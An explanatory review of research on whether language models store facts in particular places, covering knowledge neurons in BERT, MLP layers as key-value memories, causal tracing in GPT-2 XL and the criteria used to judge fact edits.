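# Knowledge neurons, ROME and model editing as evidence that language models store facts in particular places

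## What it would mean for a language model to store a fact in one place

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. Nobody enters facts into the network one at a time, but a trained model will still complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Since training changes only the weights, the link between the Space Needle and Seattle must somehow be in them.

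Between 2021 and 2023 several research groups claimed to have found where language models store facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reported that a few individual units, called knowledge neurons, express a given fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reported that facts are stored in the weights of a model's middle layers. Both groups tested their claims by changing the suspected part of the model, and both changed at least some of its answers. A good deal of later work disputes whether this shows where the facts had been stored.

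Researchers had two reasons to want to know whether a model stores a fact in one place. The first was to correct models, which go out of date, give inaccurate answers and sometimes produce offensive text. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, described editing as a way to fix such outputs without costly new data and retraining. The second was to read, and perhaps change, what a model takes to be true. Hase and colleagues used "beliefs" in a deliberately minimal sense, and found that models with about 100 million weights had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. When the input was reworded, the models' answers stayed consistent less than 70% of the time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. They infer a belief and test how well it predicts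 the model's outputs, but this doesn't show what in the weights corresponds to the belief.

### How a transformer completes a factual sentence

The models in these experiments are all transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the Space Needle prompt as a worked example. The prompt has nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tower's name lowers that probability to 0.001.

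Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Many sentences can express the same triple, so a model that stores this fact should complete "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" with "Seattle". A claim about where a model stores a fact therefore has to hold for more than one wording.

Each token starts as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and 28 in GPT-J (6 billion), the two models that most of these experiments use. The vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is its hidden state, $h_i^{(l)}$, and every layer updates it by addition:

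$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention component and $m$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state without replacing it, so the state is a running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token, "of" in this prompt, into probabilities for the next token.

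Attention builds its output at one position from a weighted mixture of the states at that position and earlier ones, while the MLP layer works on each token separately. Attention is therefore the only component that moves information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In the Space Needle prompt, the tower's name is at the second to fourth tokens and the model must produce the answer at the ninth, so attention must carry something across. The equation doesn't specify what it carries. It could be a representation of the tower, which later weights turn into a city, or it could already be the city.

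### MLP layers as key-value memories

Interest settled on the MLP layers because of their form. An MLP layer consists of one weight matrix, a simple nonlinear function, and a second weight matrix. The first matrix turns the hidden state into a larger set of intermediate values, usually about four times as many as the state has entries, and each of these intermediate units is a neuron. The second matrix turns them back into a vector of the original size. Leaving out constant terms, the whole computation is a sum over neurons:

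$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ comes from the first matrix and $v_i$ from the second. If the input $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$, the neuron's activation $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is large and the layer adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to the hidden state. The layer resembles a soft lookup table, with $k_i$ as the key and $v_i$ as the value.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats these layers as lookup tables and examines which text activates their neurons. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia. For 10 randomly chosen neurons per layer, 160 in all, the researchers collected the 25 beginnings of training sentences that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the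 25. They found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text ending partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. The patterns mostly concerned wording in layers 1 to 9 and topic in layers 10 to 16.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" multiplies each neuron's value vector $v_i$ by the matrix that the model uses to turn final hidden states into word scores, which ranks words by how much the neuron raises their scores. The paper then compares the top-ranked word with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess, but the top word still differed for at least 96 in 100 upper-layer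 neurons.

This account extends naturally to facts, because a fact triple can be treated as a lookup, with the subject and relation as the key and the object as the value, and because the MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Dai and colleagues explicitly proposed the extension as a hypothesis. The patterns in the 2020 study, however, were word endings, phrases and topics. The closest thing to a relation in its published examples was a neuron that responded to "part of" constructions, with no particular subject. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top-ranked word did match its layer's, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does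 the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, later argued that the MLP weights contain only patterns like those in the 2020 study, which they call "token expression patterns", and that such patterns do not amount to knowledge.

The key-value reading also has two versions, which give "one place" different meanings. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software tool for editing experiments, presents both. In the per-neuron version, each neuron is one entry in the table, so a fact could be stored in a handful of neurons. In the per-layer version, which Meng and colleagues use, the key is the whole pattern of activations across a layer, and the second matrix maps that pattern to a value. A fact then has a definite layer but no neurons of its own, because a great many associations are superimposed on the same matrix.

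The key-value reading still has wide support. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that individual value vectors often promote concepts that people can recognize, and used this to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on building fact-storing MLP layers by hand, cites the editing studies as strong evidence that MLP layers are a place where models store facts. Experimental support for the per-neuron version is more mixed. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search of seven models for single neurons tied to one person or thing. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the sign of such a neuron's activation made the model much worse at facts about the matching entity but left its performance on other entities close to normal. The signals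 in the other models were weaker and less consistent.

### Carrying a fact, holding it, and being the place to change it

"The fact is in layer 17" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the hidden state at layer 17 carries information about the fact while the model processes a prompt. It can mean that the weights of layer 17 hold the fact, so that the model would lose it without them. Or it can mean that layer 17 is the best place to intervene to change the model's answer. Papers on the subject shift between these meanings, though any one can be true while the others are false.

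A language model's hidden state can carry information that its weights don't store. For example, if a prompt says that an invented tower is in Lima and then asks which city the tower is in, a competent model will answer "Lima". The hidden state just before the answer must carry that information, but the weights don't store it because the fact first appeared in the prompt.

The reverse happens in the noise experiment above. Scrambling the tower's name changes no weights, so any weights that stored the fact still store it. But the hidden states no longer carry the fact to the output, and the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001. Geva and colleagues described a less artificial case in their 2023 study of recall. Early MLP layers fill the hidden state at the last subject token (the "le" of "Needle") with many attributes of the subject. Attention in the upper layers then picks out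 the right attribute for the final token, and the attention weights that do this often themselves encode links between subjects and attributes. A search for informative states might stop at the subject's name and miss weights several layers later that also help recall the fact.

The best place to edit a fact may not be the place that holds it. Every layer adds to a running total, so a change in one layer could add enough "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that other layers supply, overriding the original association without removing it. Hase and colleagues proposed something like this in 2023 to explain why their measurements of where a fact shows up in the hidden states did not predict which layer was best to edit. The weights that hold a fact may also be a bad place to change it, if they are also used for hundreds of other associations or if another layer contains a second copy.

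### From a successful edit to a claim about storage

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, set out the reasoning behind many interpretability studies as a template. Their version concerns edits to internal states while the model runs. Adapted to facts and weights, it goes like this:

1. Use some method to locate a part of the model that seems responsible for the fact.
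2. Change that part and leave everything else alone.
3. Observe that the model now states a different fact.
4. Conclude that the part held the original fact.

The third step needs a standard for what counts as stating a different fact, and researchers now usually use three criteria. Meng and colleagues illustrate them with an edit meant to make GPT-2 XL treat the physicist Pierre Curie as working in medicine.

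*Efficacy* is whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Given "Pierre Curie's area of work is", it should now favour "medicine". *Generalization* is whether the new answer survives rewording. After one successful edit, the model continued a sentence about Curie as a favourite scientist by crediting him with the first vaccine. *Specificity* is whether answers that should not change stay the same. The edit should not make the model call Robert Millikan, another physicist, a doctor, but two of the competing methods did. A wrong answer can still meet this criterion if it stays the same. The unedited model wrongly called Millikan an astronomer, and after the specific edit it still placed him in astronomy.

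Papers differ in how they score edits and what they call the criteria, which makes results hard to compare. Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Hase and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, measure the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If an edit raises the new answer's probability from nearly 0 to 0.30 and lowers the old one's to 0.20, it is a complete success by the first measure and scores about 0.3 on the second. Niu and colleagues call the same three criteria reliability, generality and locality, but Benz and colleagues use "locality" to mean that the edit changes only a small subset of the weights.

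The criteria do strengthen the inference. An edit that raised the probability of "medicine" after every prompt would pass on efficacy but fail on specificity, and one that raised it only after one exact string of words would fail on generalization. This is roughly why Meng and colleagues held that inserting a new triple with both generalization and specificity "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms".

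A gap remains between the third step and the fourth. An edit might work as an override, responding to the subject's name and adding the new object in a layer that never held the old fact. The model would then give the new answer, even to reworded questions, and its answers about Millikan would not change. The edit would meet all three criteria, but the conclusion that the fact was stored in that layer would be false. A successful edit is evidence that the fact was at the edited spot only to the extent that the same edit would probably have failed if the fact had been somewhere else. Hase and colleagues made a related criticism of validating a location by editing it. Such a test does not show that the edit works better where the signs of storage are stronger, or that changing that component was necessary, since an edit elsewhere in the network might have produced the same change.

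## Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues tested the per-neuron version of the key-value reading on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Unlike GPT-2, BERT fills a gap in a sentence using the text on both sides. The study appeared online in April 2021 and in the proceedings of a conference in Dublin in May 2022. It used BERT-base-cased, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864.

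The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset for which language experts wrote several phrasings of each relation. After filtering, 27,738 facts in 34 relations remained, with 253,448 prompts, or about nine phrasings per fact. Each prompt leaves out the object of the triple, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the model should fill in "Dublin".

### Scoring each neuron

The researchers first measured how much each neuron contributes to the right answer. Take a prompt $x$ whose right answer is $y^*$, and let $w$ stand for the activation of one neuron. $P_x(v)$ is the probability that BERT gives to $y^*$ when the researchers fix that neuron at the value $v$ and change nothing else. If $\bar{w}$ is the value the neuron takes by itself on this prompt, its attribution score is

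$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20.$$

The researchers raise the neuron from zero to its actual value in 20 equal steps. At each step they measure how fast the probability of the right answer is changing, then average these rates and multiply by the neuron's actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced this technique, integrated gradients, in 2017. A simpler method would measure the rate only at the neuron's actual value, but that can miss important neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.2 to 0.9 over the first half of its range and has no effect after that. The rate at its actual value is zero, so the simpler method scores the neuron zero, while integrated gradients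 scores it about 0.7.

When only one neuron varies, the integral is exactly $P_x(\bar{w}) - P_x(0)$. Apart from the error of using 20 steps, the score is therefore how much the right answer's probability would fall if that neuron were switched off. It measures the neuron's influence on one answer to one prompt, so a neuron can score highly because it supplies "Dublin", because it makes BERT expect a city name, or because it lowers the probability of "Belfast".

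### Choosing the neurons

For each prompt, the researchers kept every neuron that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these neurons presumably respond to the wording of the prompt, so the researchers then kept only those selected for more than a certain share of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. They call these the fact's knowledge neurons.

They set the required share separately for each relation, starting at 70% and moving it up or down by five percentage points at a time until the relation's facts had between 2 and 5 knowledge neurons on average. The average over all relations was 4.13.

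That number can't be evidence that BERT keeps a fact in a few neurons, because the researchers adjusted the procedure until it returned a few. If BERT spread each fact over 200 neurons, a stricter sharing threshold could still have cut the list to four or five. The chosen neurons may still affect the answer, but that effect has to be shown separately, and it would have to be large compared with the effect of all the neurons left out.

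Later work on other models gives some idea of how much the count depends on these choices. Wu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing via Associated Neuron Identification*, applied the same attribution score to GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 1B, with ten phrasings per fact. One phrasing gave about 24 neurons in GPT-2 and 17 in LLaMA, while all ten together gave about 107 and 91. Any two phrasings shared only 21% to 23% of their combined neurons. In one LLaMA example, "Michael Maleinos was born in" and "Michael Maleinos comes from" shared nine neurons, but "Michael Maleinos came from" shared none with either.

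Wu and colleagues do not conclude that a fact occupies 107 neurons, because they think most of the extra neurons deal with a particular phrasing and others turn up for almost any input. This is a reasonable defence of the sharing step, but it also means that the list of neurons for a fact depends heavily on which phrasings the researcher tries.

### Where the neurons are and which facts share them

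Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers. This agrees with the 2020 study of Geva and colleagues, who found topic patterns mainly in upper layers, but not with Meng and colleagues, who place facts in the middle layers of GPT models. A University of Toronto page on the work of Niu and colleagues suggests this contradiction may mean that layers are a poor way to describe where such information is. The BERT and GPT studies also used different methods on different kinds of model, so both could be right about what they measured. The attribution score may favour the top layers, because a neuron there acts almost directly on the output word, while the effect of a lower neuron passes through many later components.

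Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same selection with a simpler score, the neuron's activation. This also picked about four neurons per fact, but facts with the same relation shared most of them, and even facts with different relations shared many.

The overlap figures are decent evidence of selectivity, though mainly between relations. A fact has about four knowledge neurons and shares 1.23 of them on average with another fact of the same relation, which suggests that a fair part of the set is tied to the relation, or to the type of answer it needs, and not to the individual fact. Nor can each fact have its own private set of neurons. At 4.13 neurons each, the 27,738 facts would need about 115,000 neurons if none were shared, but BERT has only 36,864,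 so the average neuron would have to serve about three facts from this dataset alone. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports more generally that models hold more facts than they have neurons, and that a single neuron often responds to apparently unrelated facts.

### Silencing and doubling

The researchers then changed the activations of the knowledge neurons while BERT ran. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. For the neurons picked by the activation baseline, setting activations to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them also lowered it, by 1.27%.

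This is strong evidence of influence, since four neurons out of 36,864 have a substantial effect on the answer. The baseline also shows that choosing neurons just because they are very active doesn't work. We should be careful about how much the silencing result adds, because the researchers chose these neurons with a score that measures how much probability the answer loses when the neuron goes to zero, so a fall was close to guaranteed. The doubling result is a better test because it takes the neurons outside the range over which the score was computed.

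Silencing the neurons also left about 71% of the correct answer's original probability. The fact may be spread over many more neurons than the method selected, or BERT may have other ways to reach the same answer. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) describes findings that fit the second explanation, in which several distinct sets of neurons store the same fact. Under either explanation, the four knowledge neurons are not the only place where BERT stores the fact.

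The 29% figure covers only the fact used to pick the neurons, and selectivity depends on what happens to other facts. Wu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 and LLaMA. They doubled the activations of neurons identified with one prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose on that prompt and on unrelated ones. With the sharing step from the BERT study, the rise on unrelated prompts was 78% as large as on the original prompt in GPT-2 and 85% as large in LLaMA. Without that step, it was about 70% and 66%. The step meant to isolate the fact therefore made the neurons less specific to it, perhaps because neurons that respond to nearly everything also appear under every phrasing.

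In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) goes further and argues that such neurons do not store facts at all. He computed attribution scores in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to a group of 27 that he had already linked to general control of word choice, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the same neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". When he set the top 20 to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points. He argues that integrated gradients finds neurons that influence the output, whether or not they store the fact. In his account, these neurons push the model towards common function words, so removing them makes the answer that attention has already supplied more likely.

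We don't think this settles the matter for BERT, because Balogh studied one layer of a different model with a small set of prompts and leaves BERT as an open question. The rise after zeroing is also puzzling, since zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly or the ranking included neurons with negative scores. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, the opposite of what Balogh found. His distinction between influence and storage still applies to the BERT results, because the silencing experiment doesn't separate the two.

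### What activates the neurons

Dai and colleagues also checked whether knowledge neurons respond to the fact in ordinary text. They collected web pages through Bing and compared neuron activity on texts that mention both the subject and the object, texts that mention only the subject, and random texts. The knowledge neurons were clearly more active on the first group, while the baseline neurons' activity did not differ among the three.

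The researchers then looked at individual examples and found that the texts that activated the neurons most stated the fact itself. The texts that activated them least contained the same two names but a different relation, such as a statement that Dublin is a city in Ireland, without mentioning that it is the capital. This suggests that the neurons respond to the relation as well as to the names. However, the examples cover only a few facts. The texts also already contain the object, so a neuron could respond to statements about capitals without helping to supply "Dublin" when the word is missing.

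### Replacing one fact

The paper's two case studies change the weights. In the first, the researchers tried to replace a fact's object with another of the same type, such as one city with another. They identified the knowledge neurons and dropped any that 10% or more of the facts with the same relation had in common. They then rewrote the value vector $v_i$ of each remaining neuron, usually about four per fact:

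$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \lambda_1 t + \lambda_2 t'$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers (the vectors that represent those words in the model), and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed multipliers.

They tried this on ten randomly chosen facts per relation that BERT had already learned. The model's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to the same number of random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

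The authors call this a nontrivial success rate, which is fair given that the edit needs no training and changes about four vectors. But roughly two-thirds of the edits failed, and about one in seven of all edits produced an answer that was neither the old one nor the intended one. The method also did much worse than later ones on CounterFact, the larger set of test edits that Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME.

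The researchers checked for side effects by measuring how much the edits raised perplexity on other facts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the right answer gets a typical probability of 1 in 100. On other facts with the same relation, perplexity rose by 8.4 after edits to knowledge neurons and by 10.1 after edits to random neurons. On facts with different relations, it rose by 7.2 after edits to knowledge neurons and by 4.3 after edits to random neurons. The researchers describe this as little negative influence. The knowledge-neuron edits did less harm than random ones within the relation but more harm outside it, which we would not expect if the neurons held only the edited fact.

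The 34.4% success rate is weak evidence that the edited neurons stored the fact. BERT chooses its answer by comparing its final state with word embeddings, so adding the embedding of "Paris" to a neuron's value vector in a top layer pushes the model towards "Paris" whenever that neuron is active. This should work at any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt and close to the output, even if it had nothing to do with the old answer. Random neurons are a poor control because many of them are barely active on a given prompt and most are in lower layers. A more informative control would apply the same edit to very active neurons with low attribution scores. The researchers already had such neurons from their baseline, but they report only the random ones for this experiment.

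Wu and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on newer models, again with the sharing step. It raised the rate of intended answers by 13.4 percentage points in GPT-2, but by only 1.5 points in LLaMA 3.2 1B. Neither result is evidence about BERT, though the small gain in LLaMA suggests that the method doesn't transfer easily.

### Erasing a relation

In the second case study, the researchers tried to remove whole relations. They chose four that often involve private information. For each relation, they found the knowledge neurons that occurred most often across its facts and set those neurons' value vectors to zero. They then measured perplexity on the erased relation and on all the others.

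| Erased relation | Perplexity on it, before → after | Perplexity on other relations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

This is the paper's best evidence that the neurons matter more for one relation than for the rest. In every case, erasure damaged performance on the target relation many times more, in relative terms, than on the others. The experiment removes something from the weights without adding a new answer that could cover up the old one.

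"Erasing" is too strong a word, though. BERT hardly knew people's birthplaces or occupations to begin with, since a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.0007 for the right answer. Most of what it knew about citizenship seems to have survived, since it still predicted citizenship much better than the other relations after the erasure (a perplexity of 38.3 against 149.5). Even work location, which was affected most, ended up with a perplexity slightly below the average for the others.

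The experiment also tests whole relations, so it can't show where an individual fact is stored. A neuron that promotes country names after words about nationality would produce the same pattern without storing anyone's citizenship. The figure for other relations is an average over all of them, so it could hide a large effect on a closely related one. For example, erasing work location might make the model considerably worse at predicting birthplaces, since both answers are place names.

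### What the authors claimed, and what they conceded

Dai and colleagues were fairly careful in their wording. They describe the work as preliminary and the two case studies as a proof of concept, and they leave precise editing of facts to future work. Their abstract mostly refers to neurons that "express" a fact, which the silencing and doubling results support. They also write that the results shed light on how transformers store knowledge, but we think the experiments leave that question open.

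"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" lists several limits of the study. All the tests use fill-in-the-blank sentences with single-word answers, while ordinary text often conveys a fact less directly. The study covers only factual knowledge, though the authors expect the method to apply to other kinds. They had not explored how knowledge neurons interact, which matters if a fact depends on a combination of neurons and not on each one separately. They also call it an open question whether a transformer can use the facts it stores more generally, such as for reasoning.

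Some later papers dropped these qualifications. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, write that the BERT study "demonstrated the existence of knowledge neurons", and they search for similar neurons in an image-and-text model on that basis. Niu and colleagues, who used the same method to find neurons for grammar and tested the edits with rephrased queries, call the idea that such neurons store facts "at best, an oversimplification". Our view is closer to theirs. The BERT experiments show that a few neurons can have a large and partly selective effect on whether the model states a fact, but those neurons may only help to retrieve a fact that is stored elsewhere or much more widely.

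## Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues started with the whole hidden states of GPT-2 XL rather than the individual neurons that Dai and colleagues studied. The first half of their 2022 paper introduces causal tracing, a way to find which hidden states the model depends on when it completes a factual sentence, and uses the results to propose where the weights store facts. The second half tests that proposal by editing the weights.

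### Three runs on one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model on one prompt, here "The Space Needle is in the city of", under three conditions.

In the *clean run*, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save the hidden state at every token and layer, which makes 432 states for nine tokens and 48 layers. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "Space", "Need" and "le", before the first layer. The noise hides which building the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001 in the example from Hase and colleagues. The *restored run* starts from the same noisy input, but at one token and one layer the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run, then let the later layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state carried enough information about the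 tower for the rest of the network to finish the sentence.

Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run and $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) of a state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o].$$

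The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that probability is recovered by restoring one state. For the Space Needle, the total effect is 0.922. If restoring the state of "le" at some layer raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.601, the indirect effect would be 0.600.

Restoring the clean state of the last subject token, "le", has a limited effect in the lowest and highest layers. In the lowest layers, this state has not yet collected much information from "Space" and "Need", which are still noisy in the restored run. In the highest layers, attention has already carried noisy information about the subject to the end of the sentence, so the clean state arrives too late. The effect peaks in between, where the state contains the information from the whole subject but attention has not yet carried it to the final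 token. The position of the peak therefore depends on when later layers use the information as well as on where it comes from.

### Where the method comes from

The two effects come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies it to language models and explains it with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their recovery, so part of the drug's effect is indirect, through the aspirin. In a network, a neuron or an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component) takes the place of the aspirin. Unlike in a clinical trial, researchers can run the same sentence both with and without the treatment.

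Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". Most of the effect came from a small part of the network. In GPT-2 Small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

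Meng and colleagues changed Vig and colleagues' method in two ways. They put clean states into a damaged run instead of altered values into an intact one, and they used random noise instead of a meaningful swap of one word for another. The choice of noise affects the results considerably.

### The results over 1,000 facts

To find facts that GPT-2 XL knows, Meng and colleagues let the model continue prompts from CounterFact and kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalized word. They sampled 1,000 of these. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, and they repeated each corrupted run with ten draws of noise. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

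| What the researchers restored | Where the effect was measured | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 |

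Restoring one state out of several hundred thus recovers nearly half of the total effect. The paper's appendix is inconsistent with this peak, saying that restoring the state at layer 15 raises the answer's probability to 15.0%, an effect of 6.5 points. That figure may be an error, since the appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP peak, where it matches the reported effect.

Meng and colleagues distinguish a late site, at the last token in the upper layers, from an early site, at the last subject token in the middle layers. The late site was expected, because the model predicts its answer from that token, and the early site was the new finding. MLP layers matter more than attention at the early site, but that comparison is based on restoring ten layers at once. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer generally had a negligible effect. The researchers took this as a sign that the decisive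 information accumulates over several layers.

Another experiment tested whether the MLP layers compute something the answer needs or only pass information along. The researchers again restored a state at the last subject token, but froze that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run so the clean state could not change them. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such gap. So a clean state in the low layers helps only if later MLP layers can process it, and that processing is complete once the state reaches the upper-middle layers.

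This is better evidence for the MLP layers' role than the tracing, because it tests a computation and not just the presence of information. But the frozen outputs are the MLP layers' responses to a garbled name, so they may give the later layers wrong information as well as withhold useful information. The experiment also doesn't show whether the MLP layers retrieve "Seattle" or only combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of the tower.

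Some individual facts also don't fit the averages. When the model named Microsoft as the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame". The last case suggests that the model guessed from a French title and had no stored fact about her. The experiment included such guesses because it selected prompts only by whether the model answered correctly. Some CounterFact subjects contain their answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" as an example, with "Virginia" as the true answer.

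### The localized-storage hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a state that encodes the subject and output properties of that subject that the model has memorized. In their account, these outputs add up over the middle layers, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. The hypothesis therefore places a factual association in the middle MLP layers, when the model processes the last token of the subject.

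The experiments support these parts unequally. The freezing experiment supports the MLP part. The middle-layer part is based on where the peaks fall, and the last-token part on an average with visible exceptions. All the experiments intervene on the model's states as it runs, so the claim that the middle-layer weights store the fact is an inference from them.

Meng and colleagues then conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behaviour little, and Meng and colleagues took this to suggest that no single middle layer has a special role.

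The conjecture that any middle layer can hold any fact considerably weakens the claim about layers. A peak at layer 15 no longer implies that the average fact is stored there, let alone the Space Needle's location. One fact could be in layer 12 and another in layer 20, and training could have put copies of the same fact in both. Under the conjecture, an edit to layer 17 should also work whether or not layer 17 held the original fact, so its success isn't evidence of which middle layer did. Edits could still distinguish the middle layers from the first and last ones, which is how Meng and colleagues use their layer-by-layer comparison.

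Benz and colleagues traced three prompts that all end in "Paris" and found a peak at a different layer for each. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and a model that reads from left to right computes the same states for those words in both. If those two peaks are at the subject, the gap between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from the later words or from different draws of noise, not from the fact being in a different place. Three prompts are very little evidence, but they suggest that the peak partly reflects how a sentence uses the subject.

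### What scrambling only the subject leaves out

Causal tracing can find an effect for a state only if the noise changed it. In GPT-2 XL, a token's state doesn't depend on later tokens, so the states of "The" at the start of the prompt are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them has no effect. The words after the subject, "is in the city of", receive no noise either. Their states differ between the runs only in the information they carry about the subject, so restoring them recovers only that information. The model's representation of the relation, that the answer should be a city, is intact in both runs, so it scores zero even though the answer depends on it.

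The method therefore cannot locate the processing of the relation. It also favours the subject's tokens in the early layers, because the two runs initially differ only at those tokens. The design does not guarantee that one state would still have so large an effect as late as layer 15, or that MLP layers would matter more than attention there.

To check whether the last subject token stands out only because it is the last token with noise, Meng and colleagues added noise to the next token too. The effects shrank somewhat, but the early site stayed at the last subject token. This check addresses that artefact but doesn't test the rest of the relation.

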